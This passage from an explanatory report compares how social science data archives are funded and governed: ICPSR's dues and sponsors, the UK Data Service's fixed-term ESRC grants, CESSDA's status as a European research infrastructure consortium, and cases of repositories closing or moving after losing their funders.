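That year's results do not show that ICPSR's funding model can withstand the terminations, because the fiscal year ended on 30 June and the terminations affected only part of it. ICPSR expected the next year's surplus to shrink to $450,000. Many of its sponsors are agencies of the same government, so their funding can change at the same time. Sweden also decided to end its national membership after fiscal 2026 because of budget cuts, and ICPSR was negotiating with some of its heaviest users to keep them from leaving. Universities that lose federal grants have less money for dues, so federal cuts can reduce both of ICPSR's main sources of income.

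In June 2026, the latest Council minutes on ICPSR's website were still from June 2025. Later minutes might show how the following year went, but ICPSR posts minutes only after the next meeting has approved them, so members wait about six months to read what their Council decided.

### Do members-only data exclude poorer institutions?

Ember and Hanisch made this objection in a white paper that came out of a meeting ICPSR convened in 2013. According to Lyle, they wrote that membership models favour researchers at richer institutions and don't give the public access to data.

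The restriction covers a large part of the collection, and even a public-use file may be free only to members. Of the 8,880 studies whose files anyone with access can download directly, 5,396 (61 per cent) are for members. Counted by dataset, the share is 44 per cent. ICPSR's founding rules also required outsiders to pay the full cost of whatever they used, plus a charge to keep the arrangement fair to members.

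ICPSR can reply that a small American college pays little, that it helps members in difficulty, and that people without a membership can pay for just the data they need. In 2014 it launched openICPSR, where researchers publish their own data and anyone can download them for free, though ICPSR does not clean or improve these files as it does those in its main collection. The sponsored archives are mostly free to everyone. Of the studies with at least one restricted file, 88 per cent require no membership, but researchers must still apply for the restricted files.

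These replies are more convincing for American colleges than for universities in poor countries. The lowest published rate outside the United States is about four times what an American community college pays, and the scale isn't adjusted for national income. ICPSR negotiates which level a foreign institution falls into, so it may charge less in practice than its published rates. The council sets the dues, and its twelve members in 2026 come from eleven universities and a research institute, all in the United States or Canada. None comes from a community college, so the institutions most likely to struggle with the dues have no representative on the council.

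If everything were free, institutions would have much less reason to pay dues. Levenstein told the Council in 2024 that ICPSR could not afford to be free for both depositors and users. She planned to let researchers at member institutions publish through openICPSR for free, while staff would review deposits from elsewhere to decide whether the data were important enough. This protects dues, but it puts poorer institutions at a new disadvantage when they want to share their own data.

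### Do sponsors steer the work?

Lyle and colleagues write that each sponsored archive sets its own priorities, usually guided by its funder. One sponsor may want a handful of studies prepared with great care, while another with a similar budget may prefer hundreds with less work on each.

The effect was visible by 1989, when Blalock and colleagues found the collection "unbalanced in many ways". Data arrived promptly in fields with funding, such as criminal justice, but coverage was patchy where data were expensive, as with United Nations statistics, or where users had not pressed for them. Members had no systematic way to say what they wanted, so the most vocal representatives had the most influence.

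To address this, ICPSR set up a team for the members' own archive in March 2024, with groups for health, education and the social sciences that meet monthly to discuss what to acquire. The team has used website search records to judge demand. By June 2025 the archive had added election data and a new round of a Detroit survey, and it was close to an agreement for property records from the company Zillow. Sponsors also don't take anything away from the members, who can use the sponsored collections and benefit from the overhead that comes with them.

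The 2025 terminations raise a harder problem. Levenstein reported that pressure tied to federal funding was leading researchers to censor themselves, and she worried that questions about gender identity and sexuality were disappearing from datasets. A sponsor can shape an archive without instructing it, by changing what researchers collect or by ending the grant that pays for a subject. The Council can protect a few collections by spending dues on them, but it could not protect most of them, because all the dues in fiscal 2024 came to less than a quarter of what sponsors paid.

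## How has the UK Data Service survived on fixed-term public grants?

The UK Data Service depends mainly on ESRC grants that last about five or six years. It has no members to pay dues, and depositors and non-commercial users pay nothing, so it could lose its core funding whenever a grant ends. This has not happened since ESRC's predecessor began paying for a data archive at the University of Essex in 1967. ESRC needs somewhere to keep the data it pays researchers to collect, and it received only one bid when it put the service out to open competition in 2012.

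### A data bank at Essex

In the early 1960s, some British researchers worried that colleagues were repeating expensive surveys because they didn't know about each other's work. They also disliked British data being sold to the United States. They formed a committee, which invited proposals for a national archive in March 1966 and received three, according to the UK Data Archive's anniversary history, *Across the Decades* (2007).

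The think tank Political and Economic Planning argued mainly that the archive should be in London. Michael Young, the first chair of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC, now ESRC), wanted the council to run the archive itself. He thought a funder could obtain government data more easily than a university could, and would serve all universities neutrally. But the council had no computing facilities, and London was expensive. Essex offered to pay for five staff, some of them part-time, and to provide rooms and computer time.

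A sub-committee of five chose Essex. It included Young, someone from the think tank and someone from Essex, so every bidder had a colleague on the panel. The sub-committee recommended "a very close relationship, short of direct control" between the archive and the council, which is still a fair description of how they work together.

Essex then applied, by invitation, for £33,000 over five years. The archive's first two directors struggled to find any data to put in it, and the third, Ivor Crewe, was surprised by how few people used it. Its prospects improved in the early 1970s, when government statisticians allowed it to take official surveys. A funder that judged the archive strictly on its first five years might have closed it.

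The council itself was at risk in the early 1980s, when the government cut spending on social science and set up the Rothschild enquiry into the SSRC's work. The enquiry recommended keeping the council, and the government agreed, though the council had to drop "science" from its name. The cuts helped the archive in one way, because researchers with less money for new surveys made more use of old ones.

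### The awards since 2003

The Economic and Social Data Service (ESDS) replaced the single archive with a partnership in January 2003. According to the *Economic and Social Data Service Annual Report 2003-2004*, ESRC set it up with the Joint Information Systems Committee (JISC), which supports computing in British universities. ESDS had two centres at Essex and two at Manchester.

In July 2012, ESRC announced £17 million over five years for the UK Data Service, according to the University of Essex's *£17 million for new national data service based at Essex* (2012). The service took over that October. The next award began in October 2017 and was also meant to last five years, but ESRC extended it to March 2024, according to the UK Data Service's *Looking back*. The current award provides £37.5 million over six years.

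| Start | Length | Sum | Host organizations | How ESRC or its predecessor awarded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1967 | Five years requested | £33,000 requested | Essex | Invited Essex to apply after a choice between three proposals |
| January 2003 | Not given | Not given | Essex, Manchester | Not given |
| October 2012 | Five years | £17 million | Essex, Manchester, Leeds, Southampton, Edinburgh | Open competition with one bid |
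| October 2017 | Five years, extended by 18 months | Not given | Essex, Manchester, Southampton, Edinburgh, University College London (UCL), Jisc | Not given |
| April 2024 | Six years | £37.5 million | Essex, Manchester, Edinburgh, UCL, Jisc | Apparently a renewal for the existing partners |

The latest award is worth £6.25 million a year, up from £3.4 million in 2012. Prices rose by roughly 40 per cent over that period, so the real increase is about a third. The comparison is rough because Essex described the 2012 money as going to infrastructure based at Essex, while the University of Manchester's *£7m investment in UK Data Service for social science skills training* (2023) shows that five partners share the current sum.

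### "Recompetition" is too strong a word

The 2012 award is the only one that ESRC clearly put to open competition. ESRC had decided to recommission ESDS and combine it with parts of the census programme, the Secure Data Service and a bank of survey questions. It wrote a specification and invited bids but received only one, according to a copy of a later ESRC tender on Tenderbase.

No rival came forward, probably because a new host would have had to take over thousands of datasets, the agreements with their owners, and staff who understood both. The universities best placed to compete were probably already partners in the Essex bid.

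The 2024 award looks like a renewal. The UK Data Service announced that the money would support "the existing partners" and mentioned no competition. UKRI's database lists the grant as *UKDS recommissioning*. ESRC has also used "recommissioning" for invitation-only grants, such as *UKCenLS recommissioning 2025-30 (invite only)*, which funds support units for studies based on census records.

Essex has led every version of the service, while the other partners have changed. Leeds left after the 2012 award and Southampton after the next one. The announcements don't explain why, and in some cases a specialist may have moved to another university. Still, smaller partners seem more likely than Essex to lose their place when the grant is renewed.

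### What renewal makes the service do

ESRC reviews the service during each award and uses the findings to shape the next one. In 2020 it held a mid-term review of work since October 2017. A panel took evidence from a survey of users and depositors, according to the UK Data Service's invitation to take part. The service's next annual report described how it had responded to the recommendations. At another point ESRC advertised for an outside reviewer, whose report was to include an analysis of options for the next specification.

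ESRC doesn't promise to renew any funding. Its data infrastructure strategy (ESRC, 2022) commits it to making fair and transparent decisions about "adapting or stopping funding" when the money would bring the public more value elsewhere. ESRC could hardly close the whole service, because its deposit mandate relies partly on it. It can more realistically change what the service must do, who takes part and how much they receive.

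The reviews encourage the service to measure its work. In its annual report for 2024–25, the first year of the current award, the UK Data Service said it had cut the average time it takes to give researchers access to sensitive data by 64 per cent. Its staff took an average of two days to check problem-free results from the secure environment. ICPSR aims for ten business days, though its target covers all requests. The service also had 54,427 registered users, the most in five years.

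A shorter wait directly benefits researchers. Registrations and website visits show how busy the service is, but not whether anyone learned something from the data. The service also chooses many of its own measures and naturally highlights the good results. The same report advertises a record month but notes only briefly that downloads were steady overall.

ESRC can also use renewal to merge services. The 2012 competition brought several under one name to give researchers a single point of access. But ESRC then set up new services for other kinds of data, including ADR UK for government records in 2018 and Smart Data Research UK in 2022. By 2026 it listed 18 data service infrastructures, including the UK Data Service. Renewal therefore puts pressure on each service separately, but does little to stop ESRC from creating more.

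Users and depositors of the UK Data Service have less formal power than ICPSR's members do. The service has an independent advisory committee, set up in 2019, which meets twice a year. Its members act as "critical friends" and advise on strategy, according to the UK Data Service's *Enabling high-quality social science research*. Researchers who dislike the service's priorities can complain or answer a survey, but they have no vote and pay no fee that they could withhold.

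### What the fixed term costs

A service that doesn't know whether its grant will continue can't safely make promises beyond the grant's end date. The Consumer Data Research Centre, another service funded by ESRC, would close on 31 January 2025 unless it won more funding in an open competition. It therefore told researchers that no approved project could run past that day. Someone who applied in the middle of 2024 could count on only a few months of access, whatever her project required.

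The UK Data Service has not had to do anything so drastic, but it has had to wait for new funding. Its 2017 award was due to end in September 2022. ESRC extended it while conducting a wider review of data services, and the UK Data Service said in its 2022–23 report that it was at "an inflection point" near the end of its award. ISER (2023), the Essex institute that runs the Understanding Society survey, reported the new £37.5 million on 20 October 2023, about five months before the existing funding ran out. ESRC may have told the partners privately before then.

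Such a gap makes it harder to keep the skilled staff the service depends on. A university that can't count on the next grant has reason to appoint people only until the current one ends, and good curators and programmers can find permanent jobs elsewhere. Manchester's £7 million share of the award supports a team of 13, which a gap of a few months could break up. ESRC now wants data services to define career paths for their staff, which is hard when funding has an end date.

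ESRC cannot always give more notice because it depends on government budgets itself. In 2020, ministers gave ADR UK one extra year of funding and postponed a decision on the following five years until after a spending review (ADR UK, 2020).

A service can also shrink before ESRC has set up its successor. CLOSER, which helps researchers use long-running studies of British people's lives, had to propose an extension in 2021 while ESRC and the Medical Research Council established a new body, Population Research UK. After an independent review, ESRC (2023) gave CLOSER a smaller grant for a narrower set of activities. It later invited CLOSER to apply for up to four more years of funding. ESRC's list of data services still included both bodies in 2026, so Population Research UK had not replaced CLOSER.

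The host universities also bear some of the cost, contributing staff time and expertise in addition to ESRC's money, according to CRL's *UK Data Service*, a profile by an association of research libraries. This continues the arrangement of 1966, when Essex won partly by offering to pay for staff. It makes the service cheaper for ESRC, but a university in financial trouble could weaken the service even if ESRC renewed the grant in full.

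### What is a free archive worth?

Before it renews a grant, ESRC wants to know whether the archive is worth its cost. The consultant Neil Beagrie and the economist John Houghton carried out an economic evaluation of ESDS, published in 2012. According to the ESRC tender on Tenderbase, they found excellent returns on investment and extensive benefits to a range of users.

Economists can't work out the value of a free archive from its price or sales. They can instead ask users what they would pay for access, what payment they would accept to give it up, or how much time the archive saves them.

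The answers are not very reliable. Respondents will never be billed, so they can name any sum, and they have a reason to name a high one if they think it will help the service win its next grant. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the first two questions can produce very different totals. A survey of users also misses people who abandoned an application, never found the data, or benefit from research without knowing where the data came from.

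Time savings raise a different difficulty, because the evaluator has to assume what the researcher would have done without the archive. She might have got the same file from a colleague, in which case the archive saved her only the time needed to write a few emails. If the evaluator assumes she would have run her own national survey, the calculated saving is enormous, but she would almost certainly have dropped the project instead.

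The value of the archive is also hard to separate from the value of the data. During the pandemic, Treasury analysts used Understanding Society to estimate how household incomes were changing. The UK Data Service deserves credit for making the survey's first Covid-19 data available soon after the lockdown began. But ESRC had paid for the survey separately, and an evaluation that credited the archive with the whole benefit would include value that came from the survey.

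A finding that the whole archive is worth several times its cost is a strong argument against closing it, but this average return is little help in setting the size of the next grant. For that, ESRC has to decide whether another million pounds would do more good in the archive than in a new survey.

### The Future Data Services review

ESRC began its Future Data Services review in 2021 to establish what data services it would need beyond 2024. It published the report on the first phase on 4 November 2025, 19 months into a UK Data Service award that lasts until 2030. ESRC therefore renewed funding for the service, its largest data archive, before it had finished deciding what it needed. This was probably sensible, since researchers needed the data in the meantime, but it limits how much the review can change before the end of the decade.

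During the review, ESRC spent £3 million on nine 12-month pilots. They aligned policies between secure environments and tested better ways to search for data and train staff. The UK Data Service worked on at least one pilot, which developed tools to help curators describe datasets and spot sensitive variables.

The report's vision is a "federated" landscape of data services, in which each service keeps its own data and staff but all use common standards and procedures. A researcher who needs records from three services could search in one place and would not have to learn three application processes. According to the UK Data Service's *ESRC looks to the future of data infrastructure*, Alison Park, ESRC's deputy head, has said that the rapid growth of secure environments left researchers with a fragmented landscape.

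ESRC is now funding the next step through its *Future data services sandpit*. About 40 people will meet for four days in October 2026 to devise projects together, and five to ten of the projects will share up to £21.6 million. ESRC will pay 80 per cent of the cost and the participants' institutions will pay the rest. Every project must improve at least one of the 18 existing data services, and the money can't be used to create a new one, because ESRC wants "improved data services rather than more data services".

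This rule protects the UK Data Service because no competitor can use the money to build a replacement. But an outside team can lead a project, and the service may then have to adapt its systems to tools that others designed. The funding is also a one-off, so if a new search tool needs maintenance after the project ends, the services that adopted it will have to pay for that from their own grants.

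The timetable is also awkward, because projects may run until 31 March 2031, a year after the UK Data Service's award is due to end. A team could still be improving the service after ESRC had changed or reduced it.

Federation could also make the service's achievements harder to measure. If researchers find its data through a shared search tool, visits to its own website may fall even though more people use the data. Several services might claim credit for the same project. Unless ESRC adopts measures that reward a service for helping the others, it could penalize the UK Data Service for cooperating at the next review.

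Steve McEachern, director of the UK Data Service, has said that the service fully supports the recommendations, according to its *ESRC releases Future Data Services Phase One Report*. He may well mean it, as the plans resemble the service's own strategy. But a director is unlikely to attack the plans of his organisation's main funder in public, so his support is weak evidence that the plans are good.

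### One funder or many

The UK Data Service once had a second important funder, JISC (now Jisc), which funded the archive directly from 1996 and helped to set up ESDS. Jisc is now one of the service's hosts, and ESRC provides the main award.

The service's other income is tied to projects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, for example, has paid for work on energy data. UKRI's grant database also lists two European Commission projects on digital preservation and trustworthy repositories, worth about €13 million together, though that money was probably shared among many organizations. These grants pay for specified work and end after a few years. If ESRC withdrew, they could keep some staff employed but could not keep the whole collection open.

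Because ICPSR has many sponsors and collects dues, it could lose federal grants in 2025 and still expect a surplus. The UK Data Service could not absorb the loss of its main grant, but it faces that risk only once every five or six years, while ICPSR must constantly replace sponsors and persuade universities to stay. Federal cuts can also reduce both sponsorship and dues, so ICPSR is less well protected than its number of payers suggests.

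Having a single funder benefits researchers. The UK Data Service has no reason to reserve data for members, so students and professors get the same free access, however rich or poor their university is. ESRC also has its own investments to protect. It announced £100 million for the Understanding Society survey at the same time as the archive's £37.5 million, and the survey would be worth much less if other researchers could not get the data.

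That interest is probably the service's best protection, but it depends on ESRC continuing to pay for large surveys and to want them shared. If the government cut ESRC's budget sharply, the surveys and the archive would compete for the same money. In such a crisis, ICPSR's members could raise their own dues through the council they elect, while the UK Data Service's users could only ask ESRC not to cut its funding.

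## How do European countries share one archive organisation?

The UK Data Service is part of the Consortium of European Social Science Data Archives (CESSDA), which links national archives in 22 countries. The archives keep their own data, and a small office in Bergen, Norway, coordinates their work. CESSDA's members are countries, not universities or the archives themselves. Since 2017 it has been a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form the EU created for scientific facilities that several countries run together.

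### From an informal club to a legal body

European archives founded CESSDA in 1976 as an informal umbrella organisation, according to *CESSDA becomes ERIC*, a notice from the Swedish national archive, SND. An informal association can hold meetings and agree on standards, but it generally can't employ staff or sign contracts in its own name. This became a bigger problem in 2006, when CESSDA joined the European roadmap of research infrastructures and needed to become more permanent.

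Solicitors for the University of Essex drafted statutes for an ERIC, and CESSDA's management board revised them in early 2010 (CESSDA, 2010). The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the ERIC on 9 June 2017. From 2013 until then, CESSDA operated through a non-profit Norwegian company, which gave it legal status but left it heavily dependent on one government. CESSDA's leaders acknowledged in its *Annual Report 2017* that they would not have succeeded without the Norwegian education ministry.

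The law may explain some of the delay. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009) originally required an ERIC to have at least three EU member states, which together had to hold most of the votes. This put Norway at a disadvantage because it is only an "associated country", a state outside the EU that pays into the EU's research programmes. An amendment in December 2013 let associated countries count towards the majority and reduced the minimum to one EU state plus two other countries from either group. According to CESSDA's *Two ERICs*, CESSDA and a carbon-storage laboratory in Trondheim then became the first ERICs with their seat in an associated country.

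### What the legal form provides

An ERIC has legal personality from the day its founding decision takes effect. In every EU member state, it has the fullest legal capacity that national law gives any legal entity. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court without setting up a subsidiary in each country. States outside the EU must accept its legal personality and capacity when they apply to join the ERIC.

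The tax exemptions cover value added tax and excise duty. The host country must declare that it recognises the ERIC as an international body for these taxes, or the Commission rejects the application. The members then agree how far the exemptions extend. An ERIC is also exempt from some EU procurement rules, but it must adopt its own procurement policy.

These privileges are limited. CESSDA pays no corporation tax, but this exemption comes from Norwegian law on non-profit organisations rather than from its ERIC status. ERICs also still discuss value added tax as a shared problem in their joint forum, according to Instruct-ERIC's *New ERIC Forum Chair and Vice Chair* (2025). The exemptions belong to the consortium, so a national archive inside a university presumably does not benefit directly from them.

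Only countries and intergovernmental organisations can be members. A country may choose a public body, or a private one with a public service mission, to represent it. For example, the British science ministry and ESRC represent the UK, and the National Research Council represents Italy. At ICPSR, by contrast, most members are individual universities, although a few countries have had national memberships.

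The members meet in a general assembly, which has full decision-making powers, including over the budget, and appoints the director. CESSDA's assembly meets every six months, and a separate forum of the national archives advises the director. Membership of the two bodies overlaps considerably because many countries send both an official and someone from their archive to the assembly. The head of the Finnish archive chaired the assembly for years. Her successor is an Austrian ministry official who also sits on the steering board of Austria's archive, according to CESSDA's annual report for 2025 (CESSDA, 2026). Members with ties to an archive know what archives need, but they may also be approving work that benefits their own institution.

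Joining carries little financial risk for a government. The ERIC is liable for its own debts. Its members are liable only up to what they have contributed, unless the statutes provide for more, and the EU isn't liable at all. An ERIC whose members have limited liability must take out insurance.

The regulation sets no notice period or exit charge for a country leaving an ERIC, but each ERIC must include a procedure for membership changes in its statutes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/995* (2017), which set up CESSDA, the organisation continues until its assembly decides to wind it up by two thirds of the votes cast. The Commission can also dissolve an ERIC that seriously breaches the rules, but only after giving it a chance to explain itself and correct the breach.

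### Who holds the data and who does the work

Each member country appoints a national archive, which CESSDA calls a service provider. By 2024 these archives held more than 41,000 datasets and similar items, 26 per cent more than in 2020. In the same period the number they delivered to users more than tripled, although the totals don't show how evenly the growth was spread.

The shared catalogue describes these collections. Without it, a Portuguese sociologist looking for surveys on migration would have to search every national archive separately, often in a language she doesn't read. The catalogue relies on the archives describing their data in compatible ways, so CESSDA also maintains standard lists of terms and a social science thesaurus in 15 languages. A newer tool, the European Question Bank, lets researchers search the wording of survey questions. It opened in March 2026 with more than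 5,000 questions.

The national archives do much of this "central" work. The Swiss archive is responsible for the question bank, and people from the Finnish, German, Austrian, Swiss and British archives led CESSDA's working groups in 2025. The network gave nearly 600 training sessions to 14,000 people in 2024. CESSDA requires its archives to obtain CoreTrustSeal, a certificate for trustworthy repositories, and more than half have it.

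CESSDA can help a researcher find restricted data in another country, but getting access is harder. In 2025 the German and British archives began testing whether they could place data in a secure environment run by a third party in the Netherlands. The German trial ran successfully from September to November, while the British one was still under way when CESSDA wrote its annual report. If the approach works more widely, an archive without a secure environment could use someone else's. At present CESSDA's Bergen office keeps no copies of the data and doesn't arrange access to them, so it is not an archive and not quite an access broker.

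### A small central budget

In 2025 the assembly approved what CESSDA calls a "biannual budget". It probably covers two years, since the work plans approved with it cover 2026 and 2027. CESSDA's *From new members to new frontiers* (2026) gives no total, but the accounts for the previous two years give some idea of the scale.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | €1.99 million | €2.12 million |
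| Operating spending | €1.29 million | €1.34 million |
| Staff costs, included in spending | €0.62 million | €0.76 million |
| Surplus after financial items | €0.79 million | €0.80 million |
| Retained earnings at year end | €1.58 million | €2.36 million |

ESRC's annual grant to the UK Data Service is around five times what the central office spent in 2025. National governments and funders therefore pay for most of the network, each funding its own archive. CESSDA's *Monitoring report on the organisation and funding of SPs*, based on surveys and interviews from December 2021 to June 2022, found that the archives differed greatly in budget and number of staff.

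Each ERIC's statutes set the formula for members' contributions. The regulation requires only that the statutes oblige members to contribute to a balanced budget. CESSDA's accounts don't separate these contributions from its other income, but they must be modest, because members would have paid less than €100,000 each on average even if they had supplied all of the 2025 income.

Some of CESSDA's money comes from EU research grants. The EU need not be a member of an ERIC and doesn't pay for its upkeep, but an ERIC can apply for project funding. CESSDA took part in 12 EU-funded projects in 2025, three of which ended that year, and had four more due to start in January 2026. Like ICPSR, it therefore has to keep replacing short-term grants.

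A lack of cash doesn't seem to be holding the centre back, at least for now. It spent less than two thirds of its operating income in both years, and its retained earnings would cover about 21 months of spending at the 2025 rate, compared with about four months for ICPSR's reserves. Part of the surplus may be due to the timing of EU grants, because CESSDA counts that income partly according to when the Commission approves its reports. Even so, after a surplus of about €800,000 two years running, members have little reason to agree to higher contributions.

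### How membership has changed

CESSDA became an ERIC with 14 members and one observer, and Portugal and Finland joined before the end of 2017. By June 2019 it had accepted enough countries to reach 20 members, according to *CESSDA ERIC consortium will count 20 Members* (vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz, 2019), a notice on a Czech site about research facilities. Lithuania joined in June 2025. CESSDA also supports archives in non-member countries. Its director counted 12 of these partner countries in *CESSDA in a nutshell* (Wolff-Boenisch, 2024).

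Observers can attend but not vote. The annual report for 2025 lists no country as an observer. Switzerland could only be an observer until its parliament adopted a legal framework for joining ERICs in December 2022, and it became a full member in June 2023, according to vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz's *Switzerland Becomes Full Member of CESSDA ERIC* (2023).

Some countries are also no longer members. The founding decision has an official Danish text, which suggests that Denmark was among the first members, but Denmark is missing from the 2025 list. On 27 November 2025 the assembly ended Serbia's membership because the country had not met its obligations under the statutes or kept in regular contact. The report lists one employee of the Serbian archive as the country's only delegate to both the assembly and the archives' forum, so the Serbian government, though formally the member, may have had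 little to do with CESSDA.

Five of the remaining 22 members are outside the EU: Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Switzerland and the UK. The UK was in the EU when the Commission set up the ERIC, and it stayed in CESSDA after leaving. The regulation allows this, but the UK's position depends on whether it is an associated country, and the membership list doesn't show that. If it is, its vote counts towards the majority that EU and associated countries must hold together, and it could host an ERIC. Non-EU countries that aren't associated can be members but have neither advantage.

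Brexit seems to have made little difference to CESSDA for researchers and archivists. The UK Data Service led CESSDA's working group on interoperability in 2025 and took part in several of CESSDA's EU projects. In October 2026, CESSDA (2026) still described it as the consortium's British service provider.

Norway has more influence than its position outside the EU might suggest. Norwegian law governs whatever EU law doesn't cover, and CESSDA prepares its accounts under Norwegian rules. If an EU country hosted CESSDA, any proposal to change the statutes would also need the agreement of most of CESSDA's EU members, but this safeguard doesn't apply to an ERIC with its seat in Norway. However, Norway has accepted the jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice, where it has no judge, over disputes among the members about the ERIC.

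### Is the stability worth the slow decisions?

An ERIC's founding decision resembles a treaty because it commits governments to an organisation with no fixed end date. Unlike the UK Data Service, CESSDA, as an ERIC, doesn't have to win a new grant every five or six years to continue. If one government leaves, the others can carry on, and the departing country's data can stay in its own archive because CESSDA has no shared collection to divide.

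The drawback is that CESSDA needs the Commission's approval to change its tasks, its liability rules or its policy on who may use the infrastructure. The Commission consults independent experts on these requests, as it does for a new ERIC. The Norwegian carbon-storage consortium had to go through this process in 2024, when the Commission approved changes to its policies on access and intellectual property (European Commission, 2024). Other amendments, including changes to contributions and voting rights, go through unless the Commission objects within 60 days. Because the assembly meets only twice a year, even a minor amendment can take effect many months after it is proposed.

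This drawback seems acceptable for an organisation whose main products are a catalogue, a thesaurus and common standards, since archives benefit when these change slowly. It would matter more for a body that had to respond quickly to a leak or a new kind of data, but CESSDA mostly avoids that problem by leaving access decisions to the archives.

The more serious weakness is that the commitment supports the office in Bergen, while most of the data and the cost are in national archives that each government funds as it chooses. Membership may help an archive's director argue for money, because a minister who cuts the archive risks breaking an international obligation. But the UK's membership doesn't extend the UK Data Service's grant beyond 2030, and the regulation doesn't oblige other members to rescue an archive or take over its data. When Serbia fell short of its obligations, the assembly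 expelled it. The assembly called this a loss for Serbian researchers and offered to readmit Serbia once conditions had improved.

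## What happens to an archive when its funding ends?

ICPSR and the UK Data Archive have each lasted more than half a century, so their histories are a poor guide to how often archives fail. Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023), in *Disappearing repositories*, looked for closures in re3data, an international registry of research data repositories. By January 2023, 191 of the registry's 3,069 repositories (6.2 per cent) had closed. Among the 158 with known dates, age at closure ranged from one to 57 years, with a median of 12.

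The long-run risk is probably higher than 6.2 per cent, because the registry opened in 2012 and recorded few earlier closures, and some repositories open in 2023 will close later. *Longevity of Biological Databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) found that 75 per cent of a set of biological databases had closed or stopped updating after 18 years. Strecker and colleagues warn that this rate may not apply to other fields. The 75 per cent also includes databases that people could still use, and an archive's old surveys keep their value even if it stops adding new ones.

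Strecker and colleagues found no stated reason for 120 of the 191 closures. Among the other 71, the most common reason was organizational, such as a host institution reorganizing or deciding that the repository had served its purpose (37 cases). Funding cuts came next, with 27. Five repositories closed because of technical problems and two because of hacking or other security incidents. A university that wants to save money can call the closure a reorganization, so the count of 27 funding cuts may be too low.

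Of the closed repositories, 84 transferred their data to another repository, and 23 kept providing limited access themselves. But 90 did neither, as far as their websites show, so their data may be lost. One of these, BIIACS, obtained a certificate for trustworthy archives in 2013, after committing to keep its data permanently. It closed in 2018, and the permanent identifiers it gave its datasets no longer work.

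### Four services that lost a funder or a host

The four services below all lost their main funder or their home, but with very different amounts of warning.

| Service | Who withdrew | Public notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and Humanities Data Service, UK | Two public funders | Just under 11 months | Closed in 2008, though its collections stayed online |
| Roper Center, US | Apparently its host university | About 13 months | Moved to another university |
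| National Biological Information Infrastructure, US | The federal government | At least three months | Went offline in January 2012 |
| The Arabidopsis Information Resource, US | One public funder | About four years | Began charging subscriptions |

The Arts and Humanities Data Service (AHDS) preserved digital texts, interviews, maps and images from British humanities research. It had a central office at King's College London and five centres at various universities. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) and JISC funded it.

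On 11 May 2007, the chief executive of the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) wrote to university heads that the council would stop funding the Arts and Humanities Data Service (AHDS) after eleven years, according to Stoa's *Withdrawal of AHDS Funding*. JISC, the other funder, then decided it could not pay for the service alone and also withdrew. Having two funders gave the AHDS little protection because neither was willing to cover the other's share.

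AHRC weakened its deposit mandate at the same time. Researchers who had planned to give their material to the AHDS now had to keep it available somewhere for only three years after their grant ended (Rusbridge 2007, *Arts and Humanities Data Service decision*). AHRC seems to have believed that universities understood long-term storage well enough to manage without a central service. Bellamy (2007), in *Arts and Humanities Research Council and the AHDS part ways*, ridiculed this idea and thought a central service would be the most efficient.

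Times Higher Education reported that more than 800 people had signed a petition to the prime minister and that opponents feared losing a decade's data. In an open letter published there, *Letter to the Arts and Humanities Research Council*, researchers working on film and video archives complained that AHRC hadn't consulted them. They argued that if money was short, this only proved the service had been underfunded. AHRC reaffirmed its decision that summer. The prime minister's office answered the petition in January 2008, but the funding still ended on 31 March.

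AHRC kept a data service for archaeology, and the AHDS website and collections were still accessible years later. This was probably easier because universities already hosted the centres. But British humanities researchers lost their national service for new deposits and advice. *Arts and Humanities Data Service... next steps?* (Rusbridge, 2007) reports that the AHDS director, Sheila Anderson, had promised help only until the end of March. The centres' staff presumably had to rely on their universities to find them other work.

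The Roper Center did better. It had been at the University of Connecticut since 1977 when the two jointly announced in November 2014 that they would part at the end of 2015, according to UConn Today's *UConn, Roper Center to Part Ways* (2014). The search for a new home had already begun by then, and Cornell University submitted a full proposal that same month. Cornell was one of three universities to receive a site visit. Three Cornell colleges offered support, and the university matched it.

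Cornell took over an organization with its own income as well as more than 20,000 datasets. The Center for Research Libraries' *Roper Center for Public Opinion Research* describes the centre as funded largely by grants and payments from member institutions. Researchers at those institutions downloaded the data over the internet, so the move made little difference to them. It affected employees more, since Cornell is several hours' drive away in another state.

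The centre had been in crisis before. It had tried to fund itself and failed, and the American Social Science Research Council had to bail it out in 1984, according to Eschenfelder and Shankar's *Organizational Resilience in Data Archives* (2017). They found this account in the records of the UK Data Archive, which had an obvious interest in telling it that way because it used the story to persuade its own funder that stable grants were better than a rescue.

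The National Biological Information Infrastructure (NBII), a programme of the US Geological Survey, let researchers search data from many agencies on species, habitats and wildlife disease in one place. The president's 2012 budget request eliminated it. The notice was public by 6 October 2011, when *Termination of the National Biological Information Infrastructure program* (Lawrence, 2011) passed it on to coral researchers. The site went offline on 15 January 2012. Some users had heard about the plan before the notice. According to Ornithology Exchange, the Ornithological Council had already formed a coalition to save the NBII's most valuable parts.

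The saving was small by federal standards. *Budget Cuts Shutter Biodiversity Program* (Zielinska, 2012) reported that the budget fell from $7 million in 2010 to zero in 2012, while *another federal data source to be cut* (Appell, 2011) put the saving at $3.8 million a year. Both figures could be right if the budget had already fallen by 2011.

Closing NBII did not necessarily destroy the data, because much of it belonged to other agencies. Three related programmes, including a widely used database of species names, kept their funding, according to official answers reproduced in *Termination of National Biological Information Infrastructure (NBII)* (Huber, 2012). But researchers lost the shared route to the data, and even tools that ran on partners' computers lost their nbii.gov web addresses.

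Free Government Information's *NBII goes dark. Libraries do what they do* (2012) describes how libraries copied the public NBII website before it went offline. The copies probably preserved the pages better than the databases behind them. NBII was useful partly because it could find database records that ordinary search engines couldn't, and programs that copy web pages have much the same difficulty reaching those records.

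The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) collects genetic data on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that biologists use as a model for other plants. NSF had funded it since 1999. When a five-year grant ended in August 2009, NSF began a four-year phase-out of its support, which had once been $1.6 million a year, according to the journalist Bob Grant in *Plant Data, for a Price*.

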